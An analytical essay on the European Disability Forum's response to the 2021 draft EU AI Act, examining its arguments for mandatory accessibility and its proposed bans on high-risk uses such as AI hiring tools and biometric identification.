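# The European Disability Forum's response to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act

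## EDF and its advice to the Commission before the draft, 2018 to early 2021

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments amended it over the next three years. The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It prohibited a few uses, allowed a longer list of "high-risk" uses on conditions, and set few or no new duties for most other systems.

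The European Disability Forum (EDF), a Brussels-based NGO that brings together representative organisations of disabled people from across Europe, was one of many organisations that responded to the draft. EDF welcomed it but complained mainly that it left accessibility voluntary and permitted uses of AI that EDF thought likely to discriminate against disabled people. Accessibility means that disabled people can use a product, service or piece of information on an equal basis with others. EDF made both complaints most fully in a position paper of November 2021. By then it had been advising the Commission on AI for almost three years, and much of the paper's argument draws on that earlier advice.

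### The organisation

The European Disability Forum's *Position Paper on the European Commission Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) opens by describing EDF as an independent NGO that advocates for the rights of 100 million Europeans with disabilities. That number is an estimate of Europe's disabled population, not a count of members, and in 2018 EDF used 80 million. EDF's members are organisations, and disabled people and their families run it.

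The EU part-funds EDF's work. The position paper acknowledges this funding, with the usual disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's views. Such funding is common among Brussels umbrella groups, and nothing in the paper suggests that it softened EDF's criticism of the bill.

EDF's staff draft its positions with help from an email group of members' experts, in this case the group on information and communication technologies (ICT), and the board approves them. In an October 2021 paper for EDF's executive committee, *EDF Position on EC Artificial Intelligence proposal*, the staff asked whether the committee agreed with the strategy and wanted to stress any particular issues. They had already sent the draft position to the board, with a deadline of 1 November. The summary of demands that EDF published in November matches the October version almost word for word,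 so the last round of comments changed little of substance.

Members seem to have had less say over texts that EDF signed jointly with other groups. When EDF asked its members whether it should co-sign a civil society statement on the AI Act, someone at the Belgian Disability Forum (BDF) annotated the text, then concluded that the request had come too late for any changes and that BDF could only endorse it. This is only one message from one member, but it suggests that EDF's own papers are a better guide to what its members wanted.

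### The law behind EDF's case

EDF's starting point is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD), which binds the EU and every member state. In its position paper, EDF relies mainly on three of the convention's provisions. Article 5 obliges the parties to protect disabled people from discrimination and to promote their equality. Article 9 obliges them to ensure access, on an equal basis with others, to information and communications technologies and to services open to the public. Article 4.3 obliges them to consult disabled people closely, through their representative organisations, when making policy that concerns them. EDF reads Article 4.3 as giving organisations like itself a right to take part in AI policymaking, beyond the usual opportunity to answer a consultation.

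The treaty binds states and the EU, so a software company has to make its product accessible only once legislators write that duty into law. This is why EDF cared so much about the wording of the AI Act. The UN committee that monitors the convention interprets legislators' duties strictly, and wrote in its general comment on Article 9 that all new products and services have to be fully accessible by design. General comments are authoritative but not legally binding, and Article 9 does not specify whether the duty belongs in a law on AI or in a law on accessibility.

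The European Accessibility Act (EAA), Directive (EU) 2019/882 of April 2019, applies only to the products and services listed in its Article 2. The products include consumer computers, smartphones, e-readers, and self-service terminals such as cash machines and ticket machines. The services include consumer banking, online shopping, e-books, telephone services and parts of passenger transport. Member states had until 28 June 2022 to write the directive into national law, and businesses have had to comply since 28 June 2025, with longer transition periods for some equipment already in use. The EU had not yet adopted the directive when EDF began advising on AI at the end of 2018, and businesses did not yet have to comply with it when the draft AI Act appeared in 2021.

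The EAA covers an AI system only if the system is part of a product or service listed in the Act. It covers a chatbot in a bank's consumer app, for example, but not software that an employer buys to sort job applications or a program that a welfare office uses to assess claims.

Discrimination law had a similar gap. Directive 2000/78/EC bans discrimination on grounds of disability only in employment and occupation, so a disabled person can rely on it if an algorithm treats them unfairly at work, but not if one refuses them insurance or a university place. The Commission had proposed a wider equal-treatment directive in 2008, but the member states had still not agreed on it when EDF wrote. EDF is right about this gap, which is very important to its argument, but illustrates it badly. In a footnote to the position paper, it claims that a disabled person who is also LGBTIQ would be protected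 at work on the ground of disability but not of sexual orientation. The directive covers both grounds, along with age and religion or belief. It does not name gender identity or sex characteristics, so EDF would have been safer mentioning only those.

### "Plug and Pray?" and the ethics guidelines

EDF's first long treatment of AI came at the end of 2018, when the EU had no law specifically on AI. *Plug and Pray?* (Marzin, 2018), a report for EDF, surveyed how AI, virtual reality, robots and connected homes might help disabled people and what might go wrong. The title plays on "plug and play" and comes from a professor in Barcelona, who remarked that in reality people more often plug the thing in and pray that it works.

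The report's tone is fairly hopeful. Marzin describes automatic captions for deaf users and Facebook's automatic photo descriptions for blind users, but warns that the captions were not yet accurate enough for users to follow a meeting fully. Most of the accessibility problems are mundane, such as virtual reality handsets with buttons too small for some people to press, or a smart heating system controlled by an app that some people cannot operate. The industry experts whom EDF interviewed attributed much of this to computer science and design courses, which rarely taught accessibility. The report mainly recommends universal design, which the CRPD defines as design that all people can use, as far as possible, without adaptation.

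EDF also ran an online survey for the report over eight days in November 2018, and 50 people answered. Of these, 88% said emerging technologies would improve their lives only if developers took disabled people's views into account, 12% expected an improvement regardless, and nobody expected harm. Asked about their concerns, 88% named lack of accessibility, 60% lack of standardisation, 50% discrimination and 40% privacy.

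These numbers are weak evidence. Marzin states that the survey is not presented as representative of the disability community, and it left out everyone who does not use the internet. The respondents thanked by name in the report include one of its editors and its preliminary researcher. Although 88% wanted their views taken into account, few people would say otherwise. The survey does give a rough order of priorities, with accessibility well ahead of discrimination, and EDF's later papers also put accessibility first.

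The report had little direct evidence of discrimination against disabled people. Its main example is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women, after being trained on ten years of CVs that came mostly from men. Marzin argues that disabled applicants have reason to expect the same treatment from systems trained on the same kind of data. The analogy is plausible, but EDF did not cite cases involving disabled people until later.

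The recommendations to policymakers already contain much of what EDF would ask for in 2021. Marzin called for a legal framework that would deliver accessible technology and protect the rights of disabled users, with a right to redress and robust enforcement. She wanted accessibility to be mandatory in all public tenders and disabled people to be free to choose human help over a machine. She did not ask for any use of AI to be banned.

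The Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines, and the group published a first draft for comment in December 2018. EDF summarised its reply in *EDF calls the Commission experts on Artificial Intelligence to strengthen their Ethics Guidelines*. It asked the experts to build in accessibility throughout, involve disabled people from the outset and address public procurement, and it suggested questions for checking whether a system is designed for all. More fundamentally, EDF objected to relying on ethics. It argued that self-regulation and voluntary compliance could not reassure consumers, and that people whom AI might harm needed strong legal safeguards.

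The final guidelines of April 2019 gave EDF most of what it wanted on accessibility. The expert group wrote that accessibility for persons with disabilities "is of particular importance", that AI systems should not take a one-size-fits-all approach, and that developers should consider universal design and follow the relevant accessibility standards. It is hard to judge how much credit EDF can take for this, since the December version already had "design for all" among its requirements. The guidelines were not binding. EDF quoted the passage in its 2021 position paper as something the Commission's own advisers had endorsed but its draft law had not made compulsory.

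### The White Paper and EDF's five recommendations

The European Commission began the move from ethics to law with its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation document of 19 February 2020. The Commission suggested that new legislation on AI might be necessary and that its mandatory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and its particular use was also likely to create such risks. The use of AI for recruitment or remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces) would always count as high-risk.

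High-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. They would also have to be checked before going on the market. The Commission suggested a voluntary quality label for all other applications.

The White Paper mentions disability by name twice, in a list of grounds on which AI might lead to discrimination and in a footnote on facial recognition that also mentions children and older people. In its review of existing law, the Commission also noted that the EAA would apply from 2025. It did not propose accessibility requirements, even for high-risk systems. The closest it came was to suggest that training data should reflect gender, ethnicity and the other prohibited grounds of discrimination, which would presumably include disability. That might make a system's decisions fairer to disabled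 people, but it would not help them use the system.

The Commission used a hospital's appointment scheduling system to explain why not every use of AI in healthcare is high-risk, saying that a flaw in such a system would not normally justify legislation. This assumes that the patient can use the scheduler. A blind patient whose screen reader cannot work with it may get no appointment at all, even when the software runs as intended. A separate directive already required public bodies to make their websites accessible, so the gap was smaller for public hospitals. But a test based on malfunction and misuse will tend to miss this kind of exclusion.

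EDF replied in June 2020. In a summary of its response, the European Disability Forum (2020) made five recommendations:

- involve a wide diversity of citizens, including people from marginalised groups, in developing and deploying AI;
- assess the potential gaps in human rights law;
- develop specific legislation on AI, in line with European law and standards on anti-discrimination, public procurement and accessibility;
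- provide effective liability, human oversight, accountability and redress;
- raise awareness among citizens, including disabled citizens, of AI, automated decisions and the use of sensitive personal data.

Most of the five recommendations were consistent with what the Commission was already considering, since the White Paper had raised specific legislation, human oversight and redress. The third was distinctive because a law "in line with" accessibility standards would have to address accessibility in some way. As worded in the summary, however, it does not include a requirement that every AI system be accessible, and none of the five includes a call for a prohibition.

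EDF's submission was one of 1,215 contributions to the Commission's consultation, of which 138 came from NGOs and 352 from companies and business associations, according to *What rights matter?* (Niklas and Dencik, 2021). Niklas and Dencik analysed 74 submissions closely, including EDF's, and found that most of those invoking fundamental rights did so in general terms. It was mainly groups representing people such as migrants, women, older people and disabled people that raised specific problems. They quote EDF's warning that AI in transport services would most likely disregard the way disabled people travel. They also found that social rights, such as those to social security and healthcare, were marginal in the debate compared with privacy and non-discrimination, and that the Commission's questionnaire left little room to raise them.

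### Red lines, and a meeting with Breton's cabinet

Early in 2021, with the draft expected within months, EDF took a harder line by joining an open letter organised by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. The letter called on the Commission to include "red lines" in its proposal, meaning uses of AI that the law would ban. EDRi's collection *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* gives biometric mass surveillance, predictive policing and uses of AI at the border as examples of what the network wanted banned.

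EDF's notice about the letter, *Red lines for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, had a different emphasis, highlighting the danger of using AI to decide who gets social rights and benefits. This time EDF could point to cases involving disabled people, including an Austrian employment service algorithm and the video-interviewing system HireVue. EDF described the letter as in line with its White Paper response, but the letter went further than the five recommendations in the summary. The demand for prohibitions became a large part of the 2021 position paper.

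According to the October 2021 paper for its executive committee, EDF also met members of the cabinet (private office) of Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner responsible for the proposal, in 2020 to make its case. EDF does not record what they said, only that "despite our efforts" the draft did not reflect its call for accessible AI. This slightly overstates the omission, since the draft did mention accessibility as something companies might take on voluntarily, but EDF had been telling the Commission since the ethics guidelines that voluntary commitments were not enough. Its staff now planned to write amendments and take the request to the Parliament and the Council, and then into the trilogues, where those two institutions and the Commission negotiate the final text of a law.

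## The draft's voluntary approach to accessibility and EDF's alternative

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) based binding duties on risk, as the White Paper had. It classified systems mainly by intended purpose, so the same software could be subject to strict rules in one use and almost none in another.

| Category | Examples | Duties |
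|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Harmful manipulation; general-purpose social scoring by public authorities; live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Nobody may sell or use the system for this |
| High-risk systems | AI safety components in machinery or medical devices; the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | Requirements on data, documentation, record-keeping, information, human oversight, accuracy and security; conformity assessment before sale |
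| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or with artificial content |
| Everything else | Spam filters, film recommendations, most home devices | None; voluntary codes of conduct |

The draft gave most of the duties for a high-risk system to the provider, usually the developer. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, the provider would do the conformity assessment itself and then register the system in a public EU database. Only remote biometric identification would need an outside assessor. For products such as medical devices, the check would become part of the existing safety assessment.

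The draft gave the "user" lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system. "User" meant an organisation or professional using the system. Someone talking to a smart speaker at home was not a user, so the draft's rules on informing users did not protect that person.

The category in the last row of the table mattered most for accessibility because it covered by far the most AI applications. The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of applications to count as high-risk.

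### What the draft said about disability

The draft's one prohibition concerning disability, Article 5(1)(b), banned systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability in order to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. This would apply to a program built to push people with intellectual disabilities into dangerous behaviour, but not to one whose developers never thought about disabled people. That oversight is a much more common reason for products being inaccessible.

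Recital 70 stated that notices telling people they are talking to a machine, or that a system is reading their emotions, should come in formats accessible to disabled people. But recitals only explain a law and create no duties, and Article 52, which contained the duty to give notice, did not mention accessible formats. EDF correctly pointed out this mismatch in a footnote to its position paper. It would have been easy to correct, since the Commission had already accepted the principle.

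The draft addressed the accessibility of AI systems themselves only in connection with codes of conduct. Under Recital 81 and Article 69(2), the authorities would encourage companies to draw up codes, which might include commitments on accessibility, environmental sustainability, stakeholder participation or the diversity of development teams. The codes were voluntary and did not have to cover accessibility.

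EDF describes the voluntary approach as an option for providers of non-high-risk systems, as does the Commission's explanatory memorandum, though Article 69(2) referred to AI systems in general. Either way, accessibility was not among the mandatory requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 did require their instructions to be accessible and comprehensible to users, but the draft did not connect this to disability, and the users were organisations.

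The other mentions of disability were about discrimination. The Commission warned in the recitals that biometric identification may be less accurate for disabled people, and that recruitment and credit-scoring systems may perpetuate past discrimination against them. Recital 28 listed their rights among those to consider when deciding whether a system is high-risk. It cited the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and a general comment on that convention, but not the CRPD.

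In answers to a UN questionnaire in November 2021, the European Disability Forum (2021) complained that the Commission had also ignored its feedback on accessibility in the proposals for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The omission therefore does not seem to have been limited to the officials working on AI.

### Why the Commission spared lower-risk systems

The Commission compared several forms of regulation, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. It chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest. Its main reason was proportionality, meaning that a law should impose burdens only where serious harm to safety or fundamental rights is likely. It argued that wider duties would raise prices and slow the uptake of AI for little benefit. It also noted that most respondents to its consultation favoured a risk-based approach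 over blanket regulation.

These arguments are reasonable against applying the whole high-risk package to a spam filter, but much weaker against an accessibility rule, because the package did not include accessibility. The option the Commission rejected would have extended the requirements on data, documentation, information, human oversight and accuracy to all systems. We can infer little from that rejection about the costs and benefits of a single accessibility rule.

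A better defence of the draft is that accessibility already had its own legislation, and that the EU could extend the EAA if it was too narrow. The Commission did not make this argument in its memorandum. It explained how the draft fitted with EU law on data protection, consumer protection, discrimination, product safety and financial services, but left out the accessibility laws.

### EDF's case for covering every system

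EDF first argued that the CRPD binds the EU to ensure equal access to information technology, so the EU could not treat access as optional. Doing so, it said, "reinforces the paternalistic approach to disability". This is a good argument against leaving accessibility to companies' goodwill, but EDF also had to show that existing law was not enough.

EDF argued that the draft was inconsistent with four EU laws: the EAA, the Web Accessibility Directive for public bodies' websites and apps, the telecommunications code and the directive on audiovisual media. "Inconsistent" is too strong, because each of these laws covers a particular field and the draft left all of them in force. A public authority that put a chatbot on its website still had to make the chatbot accessible. EDF could fairly say, however, that the Commission had listed accessibility as voluntary when EU law already required it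 in several fields, and had left the gaps between those fields open.

EDF also argued that even a "non-high-risk" system can be dangerous to someone who cannot operate it. For example, a disabled passenger in a self-driving car might be unable to use the controls for human oversight. Someone might be unable to operate appliances through a smart-home system, and a person without an accessible manual might not know how to stop a malfunctioning system.

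The car is a poor example because its driving system is plainly safety-critical, so it does not show that low-risk products can be dangerous. More seriously, the draft would not have applied directly to it. Article 2(2) left AI safety components in cars to vehicle legislation, with only a promise that the Commission would take the AI requirements into account in future vehicle rules. Helping the passenger would have required changing that article or the vehicle rules, and EDF asked for neither in its position paper.

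The smart home and the manual are better examples. Most home devices would have fallen outside the high-risk category, yet a person who cannot turn off a heater or cooker is in danger even if the software has no fault. The draft would tend to miss this danger because it classified systems by their purpose and much less by who would have to operate them. Meeting the demand for accessible manuals would also be cheap compared with redesigning a product.

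Still, EDF's safety argument supports only part of its conclusion. In its position paper and its public statement, *EU law must ensure trustworthy and accessible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, EDF wanted accessibility at every level of risk "because" its absence can endanger life and well-being. A film recommendation service that does not work with a screen reader endangers nobody. It should be accessible because disabled people have the same right to use it as anyone else. EDF could have drawn this argument from the CRPD, and it would have been a firmer basis for a universal rule than the risk of accidents.

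EDF's last argument concerned disabled people who build AI systems or operate them at work. It claimed that inaccessible tools would prevent companies from employing these people, in breach of Directive 2000/78/EC, the employment equality directive. This is not quite right, because the directive places duties on employers, not software suppliers. An employer must make reasonable accommodation for a disabled worker, which might mean buying different software or reassigning a task.

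The practical point is strong, though, and EDF could have made more of it. The draft required people to oversee high-risk systems, and so created a new kind of job. If the oversight interface does not work with a screen reader, a blind employee cannot do that job, however well qualified. The European Accessibility Act would not normally cover such an interface.

### How the European Accessibility Act would supply the rules

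EDF proposed a horizontal accessibility requirement, which would apply to every AI system whatever its risk category. The requirement would also cover information about the system, including manuals, and would be consistent with the EAA. EDF explained the legal mechanism more fully in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (April 2022), a paper it wrote with eight digital and civil rights groups, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and EDRi.

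Annex I of the European Accessibility Act (EAA) sets out what accessibility means in practice. A product must present information through more than one sense, for example as text as well as sound. If it uses speech, people must also be able to operate it without speech. It must work with assistive technologies, and its instructions must be available in a form that people can convert into Braille or audio, for example. These are functional requirements, so a company can choose how to meet them.

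Under Article 24(2), a product or service that meets the relevant requirements in Annex I of the EAA is also presumed to meet accessibility duties in other EU acts, unless those acts provide otherwise. The presumption applies to the particular "features, elements or functions" that comply. Under Article 25, a company that follows a harmonised standard adopted under the EAA can rely on the presumption as far as the standard covers the requirements.

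None of this creates a duty to make AI accessible. Article 24(2) only explains how to meet a duty imposed by another law, so EDF needed a provision in the AI Act itself. If one sentence in the Act had required accessibility, developers could have followed the EAA's existing requirements, and legislators would not have had to write new ones for AI. The joint paper calls such references to the EAA well-established practice and cites as examples the 2021 regulation on rail passengers' rights and proposals on digital identity and alternative fuels infrastructure.

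EDF had said in the position paper that it would suggest amendments on accessibility. But neither that paper nor the joint one contains the legal text of an amendment, so it is unclear who would have to ensure accessibility and whether there would be exceptions. In the joint paper, EDF and its partners complain that the draft had no accessibility requirements for either providers or users, which suggests that they wanted to bind both.

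EDF also asked for accessibility checks in conformity assessments, since neither of the draft's two assessment procedures included them. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, would have to confirm before sale that a recruiter could operate it with a screen reader or without a mouse. But only high-risk systems went through conformity assessment. Under EDF's version, all other systems would have to be accessible but would not be checked before sale, and EDF does not explain in the position paper who would enforce this duty. This is a serious omission, because EDF's main complaint was about the lower-risk systems.

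### A voice-controlled home assistant

Under the draft, a speaker that answers spoken questions and controls the lights and heating would normally not be high-risk. The manufacturer might have to ensure that people knew they were talking to an AI system, but not if this was obvious, as it usually is with a speaker. It could choose whether to sign a code of conduct, and the code would not have to include accessibility. A deaf buyer who could not hear the answers would have no claim under the draft.

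The EAA might not have helped either. In its recitals, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) excludes specialised computers embedded in consumer electronics from the category of general-purpose computers. It does cover interactive devices used mainly for electronic communications, so a speaker sold mostly for video calls could be covered, but one sold for playing music and controlling heating probably would not be.

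EDF's version, which uses Annex I as the standard, would require the manufacturer to provide a way to use the speaker without hearing or speaking. An app with text commands and written replies might be enough, if it worked with assistive technologies. The instructions, including how to stop the device, would also have to be accessible.

This would be a gain, but Annex I would not oblige the manufacturer to make the speech recognition work equally well for everyone. Someone whose speech is slurred after a stroke could type her commands to the speaker while her family spoke theirs. It is debatable whether that is use "on an equal basis with others". The developer would need recordings from people with speech impairments to improve the recognition itself, and the EAA does not deal with training data.

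### Difficulties with a universal rule

Some AI software has no human interface. The draft defined an AI system as software that uses certain techniques to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This could include a program in an electricity network that exchanges data only with other machines. In the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper of comments on the draft, Portugal called the definition "absurdly vague" when read together with its annex of techniques. Requiring accessibility of everything within the definition becomes odder as the definition widens. The laws that the joint paper cites as precedents have less of this problem, because services such as rail travel have passengers or customers.

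Careful drafting could solve most of this by limiting the duty to the parts of a system that people operate, supervise or receive information from, as the wording of Article 24(2) already suggests. EDF wrote that accessibility was especially important for systems that interact with people, systems under human oversight and human-machine interfaces. But it did not limit its demand to these, which made "all AI systems" easier to criticise.

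The cost of accessibility is harder to assess. The Commission estimated that the high-risk requirements would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average system worth €170,000, with up to €7,500 more for verification. It also estimated that applying the requirements to all AI would cost as much as €3 billion in 2025, compared with €100 million to €500 million for high-risk systems alone. These estimates do not include accessibility, and EDF did not provide one that does. The cost must vary widely, since adding a text alternative to a chatbot is trivial compared with building a new interface for an industrial control system.

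The EAA exempts microenterprises that provide services, meaning firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover or balance sheet, and lets other businesses argue that a requirement would be a disproportionate burden. These exceptions are in the EAA's articles, not in Annex I, so an AI Act that referred only to Annex I could have placed stricter requirements on a three-person AI start-up than the EAA places on a three-person online shop. EDF asked for consistency with the EAA, which might imply the same exceptions, but it did not say whether they should apply.

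A universal rule would also have overlapped with existing duties. The EAA already covered the assistant built into a smartphone's operating system, for example. Public procurement law covered more. As the European Disability Forum told the UN, public bodies must include accessibility in their specifications when they buy goods and services, including AI, for the public or their own staff. A welfare office's claims software is therefore subject to more accessibility rules than the EAA's list alone would suggest. The largest gaps were in products for the home and in software that private companies buy for their employees, a narrower problem than "all AI systems" but still a substantial one.

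Even a fully accessible system can treat disabled people unfairly. A blind applicant may complete an online job application easily because the form works with her screen reader, but the software that processes it may then rank her near the bottom because she spent two years out of work for health reasons. Annex I covers the form but not the ranking. EDF treated such unfair treatment as a separate problem and proposed banning the software altogether.

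## Discrimination, privacy and the uses of AI that EDF wanted banned

The draft AI Act allowed employers to use software that ranks job applicants if it met the requirements for high-risk systems. The European Disability Forum (EDF) wanted legislators to ban such software, along with most of the other uses in Annex III, the draft's list of high-risk uses. EDF's position paper refers to prohibiting "several practices" from the annex, but its demand covered 14 of the 21 uses listed.

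| Point of Annex III | Uses in the draft | EDF's demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Remote identification of people, live or from recordings | Ban |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic and for water, gas, heating and electricity supply | No ban |
| 3. Education | Deciding admissions and placements; assessing students and admission tests | Ban |
| 4. Employment | Recruitment, including job advertising, screening and interviews; promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring | Ban |
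| 5. Essential services | (a) public benefits; (b) credit scoring; (c) dispatching emergency services | Ban, except (c) |
| 6. Law enforcement | (a) assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim; (b) polygraphs and emotion detection; (c) detecting deepfakes; (d) evaluating the reliability of evidence; (e) predicting crimes from profiles or past behaviour; (f) profiling during investigations; (g) searching large datasets for crime patterns | Ban, except (c) and (d) |
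| 7. Migration, asylum and borders | (a) polygraphs and emotion detection; (b) assessing security, migration or health risks; (c) checking travel documents; (d) helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications | Ban, except (c) and (d) |
| 8. Justice | Helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law | No ban |

EDF does not explain its exceptions. Some are easy to understand, since a ban on dispatch software could delay ambulances, and software that detects forged videos or passports does not assess anyone's character. Points 6(d) and 7(d) are harder to defend. Point 6(d) covers software that rates evidence, which might give a lower rating to the testimony of a witness with an intellectual disability who tells her story out of order. Point 7(d) covers software that helps decide asylum claims, and EDF warns in the same paper that disabled asylum seekers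 already face additional risks. It is odd to ban software that helps decide who gets a benefit but allow software that helps decide who gets asylum. EDF also counts the justice system among the areas where disabled people's rights are already at disproportionately high risk, yet it did not ask for a ban on the uses in point 8.

EDF cited whole points of the annex, so it asked for broader bans than its own descriptions suggest. It describes point 4 as covering systems that determine access to employment, but the point also includes software that allocates tasks to existing staff. The draft counted statistical methods as AI, so a ban on point 5(b) would have covered the ordinary credit scores that banks have used for decades.

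### The cases EDF offered as evidence

EDF supported its demand with a list of cases at the end of the position paper. It described them to the UN as examples of "actual and potential" discrimination, and the difference between the two matters.

The most prominent case is HireVue, an American company that sells video interviews to employers such as Goldman Sachs and Unilever. EDF writes that the system "was found to massively discriminate" against people with unusual facial expressions or voices, including deaf people, blind people and stroke survivors. The wording comes from a 2018 report by Jim Fruchterman and Joan Mellea for the technology nonprofit Benetech. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) quotes that report but reports no test of the system, and it points out that HireVue did not open the system to outside scrutiny. In *Employment, Disabilities, and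 the Role of Technology* (2018), Fruchterman summarised the Benetech report more cautiously, writing that AI hiring tools were "almost certainly biased" against disabled people and that data were seriously lacking.

The inference is reasonable. HireVue and each employer built a model of a successful worker from employees the employer had rewarded and promoted, and the software then analysed candidates' speech, tone of voice and facial movements. Probably few of those employees had facial paralysis or a speech impairment, so the model had little basis for judging a candidate who did. Brookings' *For some employment algorithms, disability discrimination by default* (October 2019) claims that such systems "likely discriminate", and EDF should have used similar wording.

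EDF's account was also out of date, because HireVue had stopped using facial analysis in January 2021, ten months before the position paper. The change followed what the South West Londoner describes as a public outcry, and EPIC, an American privacy group, had complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission in November 2019. HireVue continued to score what candidates said, so part of EDF's objection still applied.

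HireVue's chief technology officer called the criticism uninformed in an October 2019 Washington Post article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The company also says it measures its platform against WCAG 2.1 AA, a widely used web accessibility standard, but the standard covers the interface, not the scoring.

EDF claims that studies have found no correlation between the traits personality tests measure and job performance, and that the tests disproportionately screen out disabled people, especially those with psychosocial disabilities. There is now better evidence on how such tests affect disabled people. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), an American digital rights group, asked disabled participants to take a personality test, cognitive tests and an AI-scored video interview, then interviewed them about the experience. It concluded that "most of the digitized assessments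 were discriminatory", according to NBC DFW. The problems included colours that people with low vision could not easily distinguish and game-like elements that overwhelmed people with cognitive disabilities. The study was qualitative, so it helps explain how tests exclude people but not how often they do.

Some such tests may work. In a thesis on two commercial selection tools, Hilliard (2025) found that machine-learning scoring can make a test more valid than manual scoring does. Early data in the thesis also showed that neurodivergent test-takers had a less positive experience than others.

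EDF relied for its European cases on *Regulating for an Equal AI* (Allen and Masters, 2020), a report for Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. One concerns Parcoursup, the French platform that assigns students to undergraduate courses. By EDF's account, France's Defender of Rights objected that the system adjusted students' grades according to how prestigious their school seemed, and that it dealt inadequately with disability. EDF adds that the adjustment is even more damaging to disabled students, who may have less access to prestigious schools. This is plausible, but EDF gives no figures.

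The Austrian employment service's algorithm is better evidence. EDF reports that it scored women, disabled people and people over 30 lower, and that it counted having children against women but not against men. Disability itself lowered the score, so the bias does not have to be inferred from gaps in the training data. However, EDF does not say what happened to people who scored low, only that the system "would have" grave consequences for a disabled mother over 30.

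The Estonian case is the only one in which EDF describes disabled people actually losing something. After a reform of support for people with reduced work ability, the authorities used algorithms to reassess claimants automatically. Some disabled people "reportedly" lost benefits because their electronic health records were incomplete and nobody interviewed them in person. The procedure seems as much at fault as the software.

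EDF's examples from insurance and healthcare are mostly conjecture. It suggests that an insurer's website could detect a visitor's screen reader, infer a disability and later use this against the person. It also fears that AI triage could repeat the denial of life-saving treatment to disabled people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both risks are worth guarding against, but EDF's list of bans would not have covered them because Annex III had no heading for insurance or healthcare. The Council of the European Union (2021) added insurance to point 5 of the annex in a compromise text soon afterwards.

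When the UN asked about formal complaints and court cases, the European Disability Forum named none concerning disability discrimination by AI and suggested contacting Equinet. This does not mean that such discrimination was rare, because proving a pattern requires data on many job candidates, as Whittaker and colleagues explain. Rejected candidates do not have this data, and employers, who do, have no incentive to share it.

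### Banning hiring software or regulating it

This secrecy is EDF's best argument for a ban. A candidate who does not know that software scored her can hardly use the existing law against discrimination at work. Disability bias is also harder to test for than sex bias. An employer can compare the scores of men and women, but may have only a few applicants with a particular impairment, and some of them will not disclose it.

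Attempts to correct the bias can create new problems. HireVue applied for a patent on a system that would detect disability from a candidate's speech and mannerisms and then adjust the score to make it fairer. Whittaker and colleagues objected that this amounted to diagnosing candidates without their consent, and that there was no guarantee employers would use the result to help those candidates.

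A ban on AI hiring software would return the decision to human recruiters, who also discriminate. EDF mentions the disproportionately high unemployment rate of disabled people in the EU, but that problem existed long before AI hiring tools, so they cannot be its main cause. To justify a ban, EDF needed to argue that the software is worse than the people it replaces. One argument for this is that a single faulty product can reject the same candidate at many companies, but EDF does not compare the software with human recruiters.

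Some of the uses EDF wanted banned could also help disabled people. Fruchterman found "numerous opportunities" for AI to help them in employment. Point 4 covered job advertising and tests as well as rejections, so EDF's ban could have stopped a recruitment service from matching disabled jobseekers with accessible workplaces, or an employer from using a test that adapts its format to the candidate. It would probably not have affected live captions in an interview or a program that helps someone write an application, since neither is meant to select candidates.

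Banning the systems in point 5(a) would have caused a similar problem, because the point included systems that grant benefits as well as those that reduce or revoke them. A public authority could not have used AI to find people entitled to disability support who had never claimed it, and award it to them. A rule that nobody may lose a benefit without a personal assessment would have dealt with the Estonian problem while still allowing this use.

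The evidence justifies banning employers from judging candidates by their facial movements. Whittaker and colleagues write that no scientific evidence supports a meaningful link between facial movements and competence at work, so the practice has little benefit to weigh against its risk. EDF has not shown that the same is true of everything in points 3 and 4.

### Biometrics, emotion recognition and the data protection authorities

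EDF's demands on biometrics had more support. The draft would have banned live biometric identification by the police, but it would still have let them analyse recordings later and let supermarkets or employers use the technology. EDF wanted to ban all remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, including online, by both public bodies and companies. It argued that a person's movements or keystrokes can reveal a disability that the person has chosen not to disclose.

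The EU's data protection authorities took much the same view. The European Data Protection Board represents the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's institutions. The EDPB-EDPS *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, including faces, gait and keystrokes.

EDF asked for a ban on all biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by their physical or behavioural features. This went further than the authorities, who proposed banning categorisation by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or the other grounds in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, one of which is disability. EDF argued that nobody can scientifically determine a person's politics or sexual orientation from biometric data, but the draft's definition also included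 categories such as age, sex and hair colour. An app that tells a blind user that a woman of about forty is standing in front of him might count as biometric categorisation, and EDF had praised image-description apps in its answers to the UN. The authorities' proposal fitted EDF's argument better, although it too would have needed an exception for assistive apps that mention a person's gender.

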